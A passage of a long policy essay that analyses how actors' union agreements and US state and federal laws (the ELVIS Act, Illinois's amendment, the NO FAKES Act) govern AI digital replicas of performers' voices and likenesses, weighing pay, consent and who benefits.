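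The Vader case shows a drawback of Rothman's position, which is that permission from the person copied can make things worse for everyone else in the trade. The reading app Speechify offers licensed clones of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow, and each can read any number of texts at once. Curren quotes Tom Hanks as saying that he could now pitch a series of seven films in which he would be 32 years old forever. None of those parts would go to an actor who is actually 32. Control over his replica protects Hanks from the dental advertisement, but it also lets him compete with actors half his age. A right over their own faces gives those actors almost no help, though a union contract or a public fund might.

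### Making people less scarce

Hanks can appear in seven films at once only because a replica removes a limit that applies to everyone else. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm point out that digital duplicates, which they define as at least partial recreations of real people, let individuals overcome their own scarcity. Many philosophers think a life, or a person's time, is valuable partly because it is limited. If so, people who make themselves abundant might become less valued.

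The worry is partly about price. A speaker who can appear at only one conference a day charges for the day. If her digital replica can appear at a hundred, the fee for each will probably fall, though her total income may rise as long as she owns the replica and does not flood the market. The overexposure argument therefore also applies to her own use of the replica.

The worry that replicas will make people matter less to one another is harder to quantify. If a grandmother licenses a conversational replica so that her grandchildren can talk to it whenever they like, they may call her less. But her own attention is as limited as before, since the replica answers without her knowing or caring what the child has said. A call from her may even mean more, because she chose to spend the time on it. The danger seems greatest where people wanted only the output, such as a voice reading a chapter,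 and smallest where they wanted the person.

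## Pay and consent in the actors' agreements

A studio could fill a stadium scene with copies of a background actor's scan. The actor might want the right to veto reuse of the scan, or a payment each time it is reused. SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services, negotiated over both in 2023 and again in 2026.

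### The disputed offer of 2023

When SAG-AFTRA announced a strike on July 13, 2023, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed scanning background actors, giving them one day's pay and owning the scans. As Gizmodo quoted him, a company could then use an actor's likeness "for the rest of eternity, in any project they want", with no consent and no compensation. In *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*, the union put the payment at half a day's pay. It also accused the studios of wanting to create new scenes for principal performers without their informed consent, and to train AI systems on performances without paying for them.

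The studios replied the same day in *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). They said their current proposal let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film it had hired that actor for. Any other use would require consent and a negotiated payment, subject to a minimum. Five days later, in *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), they added that nobody could make a replica without the performer's written consent and a description of its intended use. By then, according to Fortune (2023), outraged actors had shared the union's version widely on social media.

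The two accounts can't both describe the same proposal. The AMPTP called its proposal "current", so an earlier version may have been closer to what the union described. Even the studios' account left unclear what background actors would earn if a studio used their replicas for several more days on the same film.

### Consent under the 2023 agreement

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which followed the strike, took effect on November 9, 2023. It has two categories of replica for principal performers and one for background actors.

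A producer makes an employment-based digital replica in connection with a performer's job and with her physical participation, usually a scan. The producer uses it to show her in footage or sound that she did not perform. An independently created digital replica appears in a film on which the performer is not employed. For example, she might own a replica and license it to the producer. The replica must be recognizable as her and play a character. The category for background actors is similar to the employment-based one and covers replicas that put them into scenes where they did not appear. It excludes "tiling", in which an editor copies a filmed group across the frame to make a crowd look bigger.

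The producer must notify the performer at least 48 hours before a scan, or when it hires her if that is later. She must sign or initial her consent separately, so signing the contract as a whole is not enough. The producer generally needs her consent again to use the replica in new footage, and must give her a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Some states have since passed laws that put similar limits on replica contracts.

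Using the replica in a different film requires a new consent and a separate negotiation, and the producer may not ask for that consent when it hires the performer. This timing rule does the most to prevent blanket consent, because performers are least able to refuse when they are trying to get a job. A producer planning a trilogy may ask at hiring, but only if it describes what the replica will do in each film. That consent is valid only if the producer hires the performer for the later film or she has died by the time its production starts. This exception does not cover background actors, so a producer must always ask them separately for each later film.

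Performers do not own their replicas under these agreements. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* tells members that the employer owns everything it creates from their work on a film, and that the union won the consent requirement as a limit on how the employer may use that material. Actors already had a similar arrangement for clips of their old scenes, which producers own but must ask and pay the actors to reuse.

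The exceptions are broad. Producers don't need consent if the footage stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or if they alter it for purposes such as makeup, timing, noise or clarity. They may change lines to sell a film in a particular market, such as by replacing talk of a plane crash in an airline's version. The rules also don't apply to replicas that perform stunts too dangerous for a human, or to scenes in which nobody could recognize the performer.

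A performer whose producer breaks these rules can take the claim to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money, whereas New York's publicity statute lets a court order an advertiser to stop using a person's likeness. If an actress refuses to let her replica appear in a sequel and the studio uses it anyway, the arbitrator cannot make the studio remove the scene. The agreement does not cap damages, so the arbitrator could still make ignoring her refusal more expensive than respecting it.

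### Pay for days nobody worked

When a replica appears in scenes that a principal performer would otherwise have acted in person, the producer estimates how many days the scenes would have taken her and pays her usual daily rate for each day, or the union minimum if that is higher. The replica's scenes also count toward her residuals, the payments actors receive when a film or program moves to new markets.

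An actor gets no extra payment for the use of her digital replica if her contract would already have covered the work. If a television guest star's fee covers eight days and she works three, the producer may use her replica for the equivalent of three more days without paying again. The producer also owes nothing extra for changing a scene she performed in person, such as moving her from the front seat of a car to the back. Film actors on Schedule F, a contract for people who earn a large flat fee, get no extra payment either.

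Background actors receive wages for the time they spend being scanned, but the agreement sets no daily payment for their replicas' appearances in the background. Instead, it limits how producers can use replicas to replace actors. Union terms cover a limited number of background actors in each scene, and a producer may not use replicas to avoid hiring that many people, or use an actor's replica to avoid hiring that same actor. Once the producer has hired the required number, it can fill the rest of a crowd with replicas. If a background actor's replica plays a principal role, the actor earns a principal performer's minimum for each day the role would have taken.

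### A worked example

Suppose an actress earns the minimum for one day's work on a film. The producer scans her that day and later uses her replica in scenes that would have taken three more days to shoot. The AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists the minimum daily rate for a principal performer as $1,246 until June 30, 2026, and $1,283 for the following year. In the last year of the 2023 agreement, the producer would owe her 3 × $1,246 = $3,738 for the replica, on top of her pay for the day she worked. In the first year of the 2026 agreement, it would owe 3 × $1,283 = $3,849.

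Now suppose she has no job on the film and licenses a replica she already owns to be used in the same three days of scenes. The 2023 rules required the producer to get her consent and negotiate a fee, but set no minimum. She could have accepted $50, and the producer would have owed pension and health contributions on that sum.

The 2026 agreement sets a minimum payment, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes as the day performer rate for use of the replica, with residuals if a human performance would have earned them. The summary does not describe a count of days like the one for employment-based replicas, so on the natural reading the actress is entitled to at least $1,283 for the whole use.

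| Replica used in three days' worth of scenes | Minimum under the 2023 agreement (2025–26 rate) | Minimum under the 2026 agreement (2026–27 rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based | $3,738, plus any residuals | $3,849, plus any residuals |
| Independently created | None; the parties negotiate | $1,283, plus any residuals |

An employment-based replica saves the producer little in wages. At the 2026–27 rate, one day in person and three by replica cost $5,132, while the minimum for hiring the actress for the week is $4,456. Any savings have to come from elsewhere, such as a smaller crew or fewer days on location. An independently created replica can save wages, because the minimum for all three days is a third of what the producer would owe someone it had hired and scanned. Well-known actors can negotiate for more, but the clerk may not be able to.

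A background actor's daily minimum in 2026–27 is $231. According to the union, the 2023 offer was half a day's pay, which would be about $116 at that rate. If a producer used the actor's replica to play a hotel clerk for three days, the producer would owe $3,849, the same as for any other principal performer.

### What the 2026 agreement changed

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 91.42 percent of voters approved the new agreement, on a turnout of 19.25 percent. It runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed the four-year term, and the union accepted it only after the studios improved their offer. These agreements usually last three years, so the rules on a fast-changing technology will stay in place for an extra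 year.

The new agreement closes a gap in the definition of replicas. The 2023 text required the performer's physical participation, but producers can now build a replica from the footage they shoot for the film itself. A producer could argue that such a replica was not employment-based because it involved no scan, but it was not independently created either, since the performer had a job on the film. The Association of Talent Agents reports that these "no scan" replicas now count as employment-based, with all the same protections. The new agreement also defines "scripted" as referring to a script that the performer received by the last day she performed the scene. Otherwise, a producer could rewrite the scene afterward and argue that altering her performance merely followed the script.

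Under the 2023 rules, a studio could use a replica of an actress's voice to dub her into another language, such as Portuguese, without her consent. The new agreement requires her consent for this dubbing in films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027.

In *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told members that a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had already agreed to that use. The current agreement bars studios from using a replica during a strike when the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. It also bans replicas that show minors nude or in simulated sexual activity. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for these protections unless the union approves the buyer.

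The rules on synthetic performers, which the agreement calls Synthetics, are stricter too. In 2023 a producer that wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Producers now also state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The two sides did not define that phrase, according to TheWrap, but a producer must show the added value compared with both a human performer and a digital replica. If a producer breaks these rules, an arbitrator may award more than an actor would have earned in the role.

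On AI training, the union won only the right to notice and discussion of some licenses. A studio must tell the union about a license that lets an outside company train a publicly available commercial AI system on performances, and must discuss the license, including any payment, if the union asks. These duties do not apply when a studio trains its own model, licenses performances to an affiliate, or gives them away.

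### The stricter contract for commercials

Advertisers had already accepted more a year earlier, in the 2025 Commercials Contract. Producers may not use commercials made under the contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent, according to a summary by SAG-AFTRA (2025). The contract's AI terms apply even to performances recorded before it took effect, according to the text published by SAG-AFTRA (2025).

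Studios' film libraries are worth money to companies that train video models, while advertisers mostly want their old commercials to disappear once a campaign ends. That may explain why their agreements differ, though neither has said so. In its FAQ after the 2023 deal, the union told members that it could not have won an outright ban on training in that round and that the courts were still considering the legal question.

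The commercials contract also forbids advertisers to use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that does so must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned for the role. If the use is permitted and the synthetic performer appears with at least one human on camera, the advertiser must pay the benefit funds one and a half session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a day's shoot), plus any fees due for running the commercial. If the commercial has no human performer on camera, the advertiser and the union bargain over the amount.

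An advertiser pays an actor at least one and a half session fees for each commercial that uses her replica, unless her pay already covers the work. By contrast, a film producer pays the same for a day's work by replica as for a day in person. Advertisers must delete the replica within 90 days after their permission to keep it expires.

Under the commercials agreement, an advertiser needs consent, and must pay at least a session fee, if it gives an AI system an actor's name, photograph or recording to create a synthetic performer, even if the result doesn't look like her. Under the 2023 film agreement, the producer needed consent only if it used the actor's name and a facial feature in the prompt and the resulting figure had a recognizable feature of hers, such as her eyes or nose. The film rule protects the actor's features, while the commercials rule also treats her as a source of material,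 which is closer to the labor argument that people should earn something when a machine builds on their work.

### Sorting the clauses by rationale

These contracts are compromises between two sides with unequal needs, so a clause does not prove that the reason behind it is good. But they show which reasons performers were willing to bargain for. Some clauses fit more than one rationale, and the table gives the closest.

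| Rationale | Clauses that fit it best | Form of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Pay for scanning time; notice and talks when studios license performances for training; payment for prompting with an actor's name or recordings | Mostly payment |
| Dignity (autonomy interest) | Specific descriptions; new consent for each film; consent for dubbing | Veto |
| Dignity (narrow interest) | Ban on sexualized replicas of minors; explicit consent for nude or offensive uses in commercials | Ban or veto |
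| Reputation | Consent for substantial changes to a performance, in part | Veto |
| Market substitution | Pay by the day; required hiring of background actors; limits on Synthetics; strike rule | Payment and limits on use |

The hotel clerk receives $3,849 for three days on which she did no work, so her daily pay is not a reward for labor. The producer pays her because it would otherwise have had to hire her. This also explains the exceptions. The guest star who has already received a fee for eight days loses nothing when her replica fills three of them, so the producer owes her nothing more. One could still argue that the replica depends on the performer's acting and that she deserves a share of the value it adds, but the formula does not measure that value.

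The strike rule stops a studio from using an actress's replica during a strike, even if she agreed in advance and is happy for the studio to use it while her colleagues picket. This makes the rule harder to defend as a matter of autonomy. It protects performers as a group, because a strike is less effective if the studio can carry on with their replicas. A ban on sexualized replicas of children also overrides consent, but it does so because such a use is unacceptable even if a parent agrees to it.

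Payments into the benefit plans work for cases like Tilly Norwood's because a fund can receive the money without any actress having to show that she lost the part. The solution is rough, since a pension plan also pays people who would never have competed for the role, but it fits an argument about the trade as a whole better than one performer's claim would.

Reputation gets the least attention in the agreements. The definition of an independently created replica covers only figures playing a character, so it excludes a replica that shows an actor as himself, the kind most likely to attribute to him opinions he does not hold. Publicity and false-endorsement law can deal with many of these cases, which may be why the union did not need to. A duty to tell viewers about an authorized replica would mainly protect the audience, which was not represented in the negotiations.

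### When refusing a scan costs the job

The consent requirement does not stop a producer from refusing to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, as the union acknowledges in its own FAQ. Producers could always turn people away for almost any reason, and some already made scanning a condition of the job without being open about it. Performers gained advance notice, so they learn about the scan before they accept the job instead of on the set.

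Under the commercials contract, a producer that first asks for consent on the day of the shoot may dismiss a performer who refuses in good faith. It must pay her for that day, but she loses any later fees for running the commercial. The 2026 film agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for seeking consent to a scan, though they do not have to volunteer it.

A star can still veto a scan because the film may not happen without her and she can strike the clause from her contract. A background actor who refuses probably loses $231, and the producer hires someone else. Kirkpatrick's example of a forged check shows why consent matters, but A would have much less control over his money if B could refuse to employ anyone who would not sign a check.

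The ban on asking for consent to reuse a replica during hiring helps an actor because she already has the job when the question comes up, so she can refuse without losing it. But this gives her bargaining power only if the producer needs her in particular. If she played a hotel clerk, for example, the producer might need her replica because audiences have already met the character. If it only wants another face in the crowd, it can use a replica of someone who agrees.

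A veto therefore protects performers best when they are hard to replace. A minimum payment matters more for those who are easy to replace, because it prevents them from competing for work by accepting ever lower pay for their replicas. It does nothing for a performer who would refuse at any price. Protecting her would require producers to hire without regard to whether performers accept a scan, which would be hard to enforce because casting directors can reject people without explaining why. One performer's consent also does not protect others, as the Darth Vader dispute showed. When an actress lets a studio dub her with a clone of her own voice, she exercises the autonomy she won in 2026, but a dubbing actor in São Paulo may lose a job.

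### How to tell whether pay or refusal works better

Performers could refuse the use of independently created replicas under both agreements, but the minimum payment arrived only in 2026. The fees in their contracts will give some useful evidence of which matters more. If fees for modest roles now cluster at the $1,283 minimum, performers were probably getting less before, and the minimum matters more to their pay than the right to refuse. If most fees are well above it, the right to refuse is probably worth more to them. The comparison would have to allow for fame, since people who own a replica worth licensing are likely to be better known than the hotel clerk.

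Dubbing is a test of whether the right to refuse can earn actors money when no price is set for their permission. If studios start paying for permission after July 2027, the right will have done so. If studios instead make permission a standard condition of hiring and pay nothing extra for it, the right will have had little effect beyond the paperwork.

To see whether payment protects jobs, researchers would need to count the days for which performers are paid, both in person and by replica. That total could hold steady even if performers spent less time on set. If it fell while producers used more Synthetics, the cost of replicas might be leading producers to use Synthetics instead, though researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as a drop in production. The requirement to compare a Synthetic with a replica is supposed to prevent this substitution, so the first arbitrations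 over "significant additional value" will be important.

Researchers can't tell from earnings whether performers were able to refuse a scan. To find out, they would need to count the performers who declined and still got the job, separately for stars, day performers and background actors. They could also ask those who signed whether they would have agreed if the job hadn't depended on it. Those who say no may have had no real choice, even if they were paid fairly.

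## Whom the replica statutes protect

The actors' agreements protect people who work under a union contract. A schoolteacher who hears a clone of her voice in a stranger's video has to rely on a statute, and legislators have had to decide whether to give her the same claim as a film star. The labor and market-substitution rationales favor performers, whose work is worth copying and who could lose jobs to a replica. The dignity rationale covers the teacher too. The reputation rationale covers her only partly, since it protects her good name but does little for her if the video is harmless.

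Most of the new statutes define protection broadly enough to include her. But their rules on damages, transfers and who may sue often matter more than those definitions, and many of those rules mainly help people who already earn money from their voice or face.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Both chambers of Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in March 2024. It took effect that July, according to AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*, attributed the bill's quick passage to concern about AI, particularly in the recording industry. The Tennessee Governor's Office, in *PHOTOS*, an announcement of the signing, wrote that musicians faced "the theft of their integrity, identity, and humanity" and that this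 threatened jobs. The first reason is based on dignity and the second on market substitution, but both concern artists.

Tennessee law already gave "every individual" a property right in the use of their name, photograph or likeness, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The ELVIS Act (State of Tennessee, *House Bill No. 2091*) added voice, which it defined as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices* notes that this includes simulations. The singer in *Midler* needed a widely known voice, but a bus driver whose colleagues would recognize his voice seems to meet the Tennessee definition. Read literally, the definition also covers a human impressionist's imitation.

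The older part of Tennessee's law covers advertising, sales and fundraising. The ELVIS Act added liability for anyone who publishes or distributes a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorize it. The new provision does not require a commercial use (Wilson Sonsini, *The ELVIS Act*). The schoolteacher in the free comic video probably has no claim under New York's general publicity statute but would probably have one in Tennessee.

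Winning would not bring her much money, however. The Tennessee statute generally awards the claimant's losses and the copier's profits, with no fixed minimum, and a free video may produce neither. She could get a court order to stop the video, but she might spend far more on a lawyer than she recovered. A country singer with the same claim could seek lost licensing fees.

The act also makes a supplier liable for software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", if the supplier knows the person has not agreed. A website that sells a clone of one country star's voice fits that description. A general tool that can copy anyone from a short recording is a harder case, because it isn't built around any one person. A court could decide that the act covers such a tool because its main function is to copy whichever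 individual the user chooses. If the provision covers only tools built to copy one specific person, it mostly helps the famous, since few people would build a product to imitate someone who isn't well known.

The Right of Publicity Roadmap describes the rights under Tennessee's act as "freely assignable and licensable", so a Tennessean can sell them outright, as Nimmer would have wanted. But a 19-year-old singer who sells all her rights to a manager may later need the manager's permission to release a clone of her own voice. The act recognizes her right initially but gives her no veto after the sale.

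Record companies get a power that other employers do not. A company that has an exclusive recording contract with an artist, or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings, can sue to enforce the artist's rights. Market substitution explains this power better than dignity does, because a record company has no voice of its own and cannot be humiliated. A fake song can take listeners from the company's releases as well as from the singer, and the company has often paid to record and promote those releases. An artist may gain when a label pays for the lawyers, but the two can also disagree, for example if a singer enjoys her fans' homemade clones and does not want anyone to sue the fans.

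### State laws after Tennessee

Illinois amended its publicity law in 2024, effective January 1, 2025. The original statute, from the late 1990s, describes the right of publicity as a right "to control and to choose whether and how" others use one's identity for commercial purposes. This wording is about autonomy, but the limit to commercial purposes leaves out much of what people might want to control.

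The amendment removes that limit for digital replicas. Nobody may knowingly distribute a sound recording or audiovisual work that contains an unauthorized replica, even without hoping to make money. The replica must be one that a reasonable person would take to be the individual's voice or likeness, and the individual need not be famous. Illinois also lets a successful claimant recover $1,000 if she can't prove a larger loss, a modest sum that Tennessee does not offer the schoolteacher. Legislators also added enforcement rights for recording artists, so the music industry's concerns shaped this law too.

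Other states have concentrated on deception. Utah extended its publicity statute to AI-generated content in 2025. That statute grew out of a rule against advertising that implies a person's approval or endorsement, similar to the Lanham Act's false-endorsement claim. Also in 2025, Washington made it a crime to pass off a forged digital likeness as genuine in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, and Pennsylvania created the offense of digital forgery.

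Kirkpatrick would call a fake a forgery even if its maker never showed it to anyone, but in Washington and Pennsylvania the crime depends on what the maker intends to do to other people. A parent who sends money after hearing a clone of her son's voice is as much a victim of that crime as the son is. Neither needs a marketable identity. They also don't need to pay a lawyer, because a prosecutor brings the case, but they can't make the prosecutor bring one. Other state laws of this period regulate replica contracts or protect dead performers.

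### New York's label for invented performers

New York passed a law in December 2025 that protects people who watch advertisements but gives no rights to the people whose faces might appear in them. Since June 2026, the law has required advertisers to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they knowingly use. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

A synthetic performer does not replicate a real person, so no one would own a right based on labor or dignity. The law applies whether or not the advertisement harms anyone's reputation, and it treats viewers as entitled to know whether the person on the screen exists.

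Actors may still benefit from the law, which SAG-AFTRA supported, because an advertiser worried about how customers will react to the label may hire a human model instead. But the law exempts audio advertisements, and voice actors have the best evidence of losing work to synthetic substitutes. Its definition also leaves out replicas of recognizable people. The law would require a label on a New York shampoo commercial featuring Tilly Norwood but not on one featuring a licensed replica of Tom Hanks, even though viewers might more easily believe that Hanks had really been filmed.

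### The NO FAKES Act

A federal statute would give people in every state the same basic claim. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the bill introduced on May 20, 2026, was the fourth version in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee then rewrote it, and the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, contains the committee's text.

As in the 2025 version, a digital replica must be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular individual. Either the individual did not perform in the work, or someone materially altered the fundamental character of the performance. The definition excludes sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorized. It also excludes Ula Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler, which was not computer-generated, so singers would still need state law against human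 sound-alikes.

The bill gives the right to every person, living or dead, whether or not they ever made money from their identity. It allows a claim only when somebody makes a replica available to the public, so it does not cover a pornographic fake that its maker keeps private. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's main sponsors, has presented it as a tool against online scams. It would cover the fake dental advertisement, but a cloned voice in a telephone call to one parent probably does not count as available to the public.

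The fixed damages do the most to make the right useful to people who aren't famous. An individual who violates it owes at least $5,000 for each work containing the replica, and a company that is not an online service owes at least $25,000. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to follow the bill's rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. Claimants can instead recover their actual losses and the copier's profits if these are greater, and the court must make a losing defendant pay reasonable lawyers' fees. Bronco Charlie, who won six cents, could claim $25,000 from a company that published his replica, without proving hurt feelings or market value.

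### A coincidence involving a star

In the committee's version, market value matters for living people in one exception. Nobody is liable for a replica that resembles a real person purely by coincidence if that person has no public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. If a studio generates a shopkeeper for a film and he happens to look exactly like an unknown bus driver, the driver has no claim. If the shopkeeper happened to look like a famous actor, the exception would not apply, but the studio would be liable only if it knew about the resemblance or avoided finding out, and it could escape liability by promptly removing the film.

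This distinction makes sense under the reputation rationale, because audiences would think the actor had taken part and few would recognize the driver. It is harder to justify under the dignity rationale, because the driver's passengers would recognize him and he has as much authority over his face as an actor does. Defenders could reply that almost any realistic face resembles somebody, so the studio could hardly use synthetic performers if everyone who resembled one could object. That is a good reason for the exception, but it also applies when a synthetic performer happens to resemble an actor.

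A better reason for treating them differently is that a coincidental resemblance is less believable when the person is famous. A video model has probably learned from many images of the actor and few or none of the driver. But in either case the studio would have to show that the resemblance was *purely* coincidental, and a court could reject that explanation if the evidence was weak. The bill also prevents studios from using a disclaimer as evidence of coincidence.

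OpenAI's Sky voice shows another difficulty. The bill does not settle whether an actress's consent is enough if a computer-generated voice based on hers is readily identifiable to the public as Scarlett Johansson's, so a court would have to decide whose voice it was. The exception for coincidence could not protect OpenAI, since Johansson is famous.

### Licenses and heirs

Living people could not transfer the federal right. Under the committee's text, they also could not lose it through bankruptcy or a court order. They could license it only in writing, for no more than ten years, and with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A license for someone under 18 would last no more than five years, end by the person's eighteenth birthday and need a court's approval. These limits would not apply to licenses under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas.

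The ban on transfer reflects the dignity rationale. Even so, films a studio made under a valid license could stay in circulation after the license expired.

The right would last for ten years after death. The heirs, or anyone else who had acquired it, could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent public use. The committee added that the continued sale of a recording or film in which the person is identifiable counts as such use. Under the bill, a singer and a schoolteacher would have the same right while alive. Ten years after their deaths, the singer's heirs could renew it because her old albums were still on sale, while the schoolteacher's heirs would normally lose it.

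### Tools, platforms and state law

The bill would make toolmakers liable for supplying a product that is primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual" without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Otherwise, it would protect suppliers of general-purpose tools from liability for the replicas their users publish. As in Tennessee, this part of the bill would probably help celebrities most. A private person copied with a general-purpose tool would have a claim against whoever published the copy, if she could find them. She could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the uploader.

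She may get more help from the rules for platforms. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the bill mainly as a requirement to remove unlicensed deepfakes. A person would send the platform a notice identifying the replica, and the platform would have to remove it as soon as feasible to keep its protection from liability. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to block later copies with the same digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. The teacher would not need a lawyer to send a notice, but the bill does not generally require platforms to search for replicas. An edited copy might have a different fingerprint, and she would then have to find it and send another notice, whereas a record company can pay someone to search.

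The bill classifies the right as intellectual property. Goodyear was willing to accept that label so that Section 230 would not shield platforms from these claims.

The federal right would displace some state claims over replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, but it would keep those that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act and the Illinois amendment both meet that deadline, the Illinois amendment by one day. State statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas would remain in force regardless of when they passed. Because many older claims would remain, a film distributor could still face different rules in different states.

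### Supporters, critics and the Senate floor

Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that the judiciary committee advanced the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. Two days before the vote, Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, described an open letter from the union's members supporting the bill.

On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected on free-speech grounds (Chapman 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). Senator Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who introduced the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". It had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session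 ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Supporters present the NO FAKES Act as a law for everyone. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, includes the argument that Tom Hanks and an eighth-grader need the same protection. *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from the RIAA, the trade group for American record companies, also promises protection for people who are not celebrities, and adds that platforms would face fewer lawsuits if they removed replicas promptly. The case for a national right is strong for the eighth-grader, whose protection now depends on where she lives. Federal law already makes it a crime to publish sexual images of her without consent, but it offers her much less protection against a humiliating fake that isn't sexual.

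As in Tennessee, a record company with an exclusive contract or distribution license could sue over replicas of its recording artists. Nobody would have a comparable power to sue for an adult schoolteacher, though a parent or guardian could sue for the eighth-grader.

Rothman has criticized such legislation for letting companies gain control over other people's identities. The ban on transfers partly addresses this concern, but an exclusive license can still give a label control over a singer's replica for ten years. The bill also treats an exclusive licensee as a "right holder" who can authorize uses. The singer's protection would depend heavily on how strictly courts read "reasonably specific". She would learn far more about how her replica may be used from a clause that permits "promotional videos for the artist's albums" than from one that permits "entertainment and related purposes".

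The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, shares this worry. Complete Music Update (2026) quotes the group's warning that the bill "could also undermine the rights of the people it is supposed to protect" through licenses to studios and labels. Supporters can reply that no performer could be paid for a replica without licenses, and that a ten-year limit is better than the permanent sale Tennessee allows. Both points are fair, but a shorter limit or a right to withdraw would protect a young singer better and still let her earn money.

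Rothman's complaint that legislators neglect deception also applies to the NO FAKES Act. Under the bill, labeling an unauthorized replica "AI-generated" would be no defense, and an authorized replica would need no label, however convincing it was. Mayor Adams's calls would be lawful under the bill because he agreed to them.

### The laws against the four rationales

| Law | Labor | Dignity | Reputation | Market substitution |
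|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Strong: people can sell the right like other property | Partial: everyone has a veto but can sell it | Weak: nobody has to be misled | Strong: record companies can sue for their artists |
| Illinois's amended publicity law | Weak: no work is required | Strong: a right to choose, extended to noncommercial replicas | Weak: recognition is enough | Partial: extra enforcement rights for recording artists |
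| Washington and Pennsylvania forgery crimes | None | Partial: Washington's covers harassment and intimidation | Strong: the crimes target harmful fakes that can pass as real | None |
| New York's disclosure law | None | None | Partial: it prevents deception, but no real person's name is at stake | Partial: the label may favor human actors |
| NO FAKES Act (not enacted) | Weak: no work is required | Strong: everyone has the right and cannot sell it while alive | Weak: labels are no defense, and authorized replicas need none | Partial: record companies can sue, and heirs' renewals depend on public use |

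### Counting the beneficiaries

Court records from Tennessee and Illinois could show who uses these rights. Researchers would sort claimants into performers, record companies, heirs or buyers, and people with no public career, then compare how often each group sued and how much it recovered and spent. They would also check whether the artist joined or supported each record company's suit. If companies often sued over replicas their artists had welcomed, the laws would be protecting the company's market more than the artist's choice.

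Lawsuit counts alone would be misleading, because record companies can afford to sue and most schoolteachers can't. Surveying a random sample of people about whether anyone had published a replica of them would show what share of victims were private people. If private people made up most of the victims but almost none of the claimants, a statute that covers everyone would have done little for them. Private settlements would make that gap look larger than it is, so the survey should cover those too.

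The most useful figures for showing whom the NO FAKES Act protects would concern takedown notices, since private people are more likely to send a notice than to sue. Platforms could report how many notices came from individuals and how many from companies, how long each group waited, and how often the same replica returned in an edited form. The bill does not require platforms to publish these figures, but it does require a public directory of renewed rights in dead people's likenesses and voices, which researchers could check for private people such as schoolteachers.

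New York's law offers a rough test of whether labels help actors. The law covers on-screen synthetic performers but not audio advertisements, so researchers could compare paid work for on-camera actors and voice actors before and after June 2026. A relative gain for on-camera actors would suggest that the label had made advertisers more willing to hire humans, unless synthetic voices had improved faster than synthetic faces.

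## Licenses, old recordings and the dead

A singer who agrees to a replica of her voice might license it for one advertisement or for ten years of recordings, or she might sell the power to approve every future use. If her right to control the replica comes from the work that made her voice valuable, that right seems to be property that she can sell and leave to her children. If it comes from her voice being part of her, she can still permit particular uses, but it is doubtful that she can transfer the power to decide or that anyone can inherit it.

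The same disagreement affects people who never meant to license a replica. Many performers signed contracts or sold recordings before anyone could clone a voice, and companies now argue that those permissions cover cloning.

### Two voice actors and a research project

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York who sold recordings to anonymous buyers on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. In 2020, Lehrman's buyer told him that the recordings were for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that they would serve no other purpose, and he earned $1,200. Sage's buyer approached her in 2019 about test scripts for radio advertisements. He said that the scripts would stay inside the company and that they "will not require rights of any sort". She earned $400.

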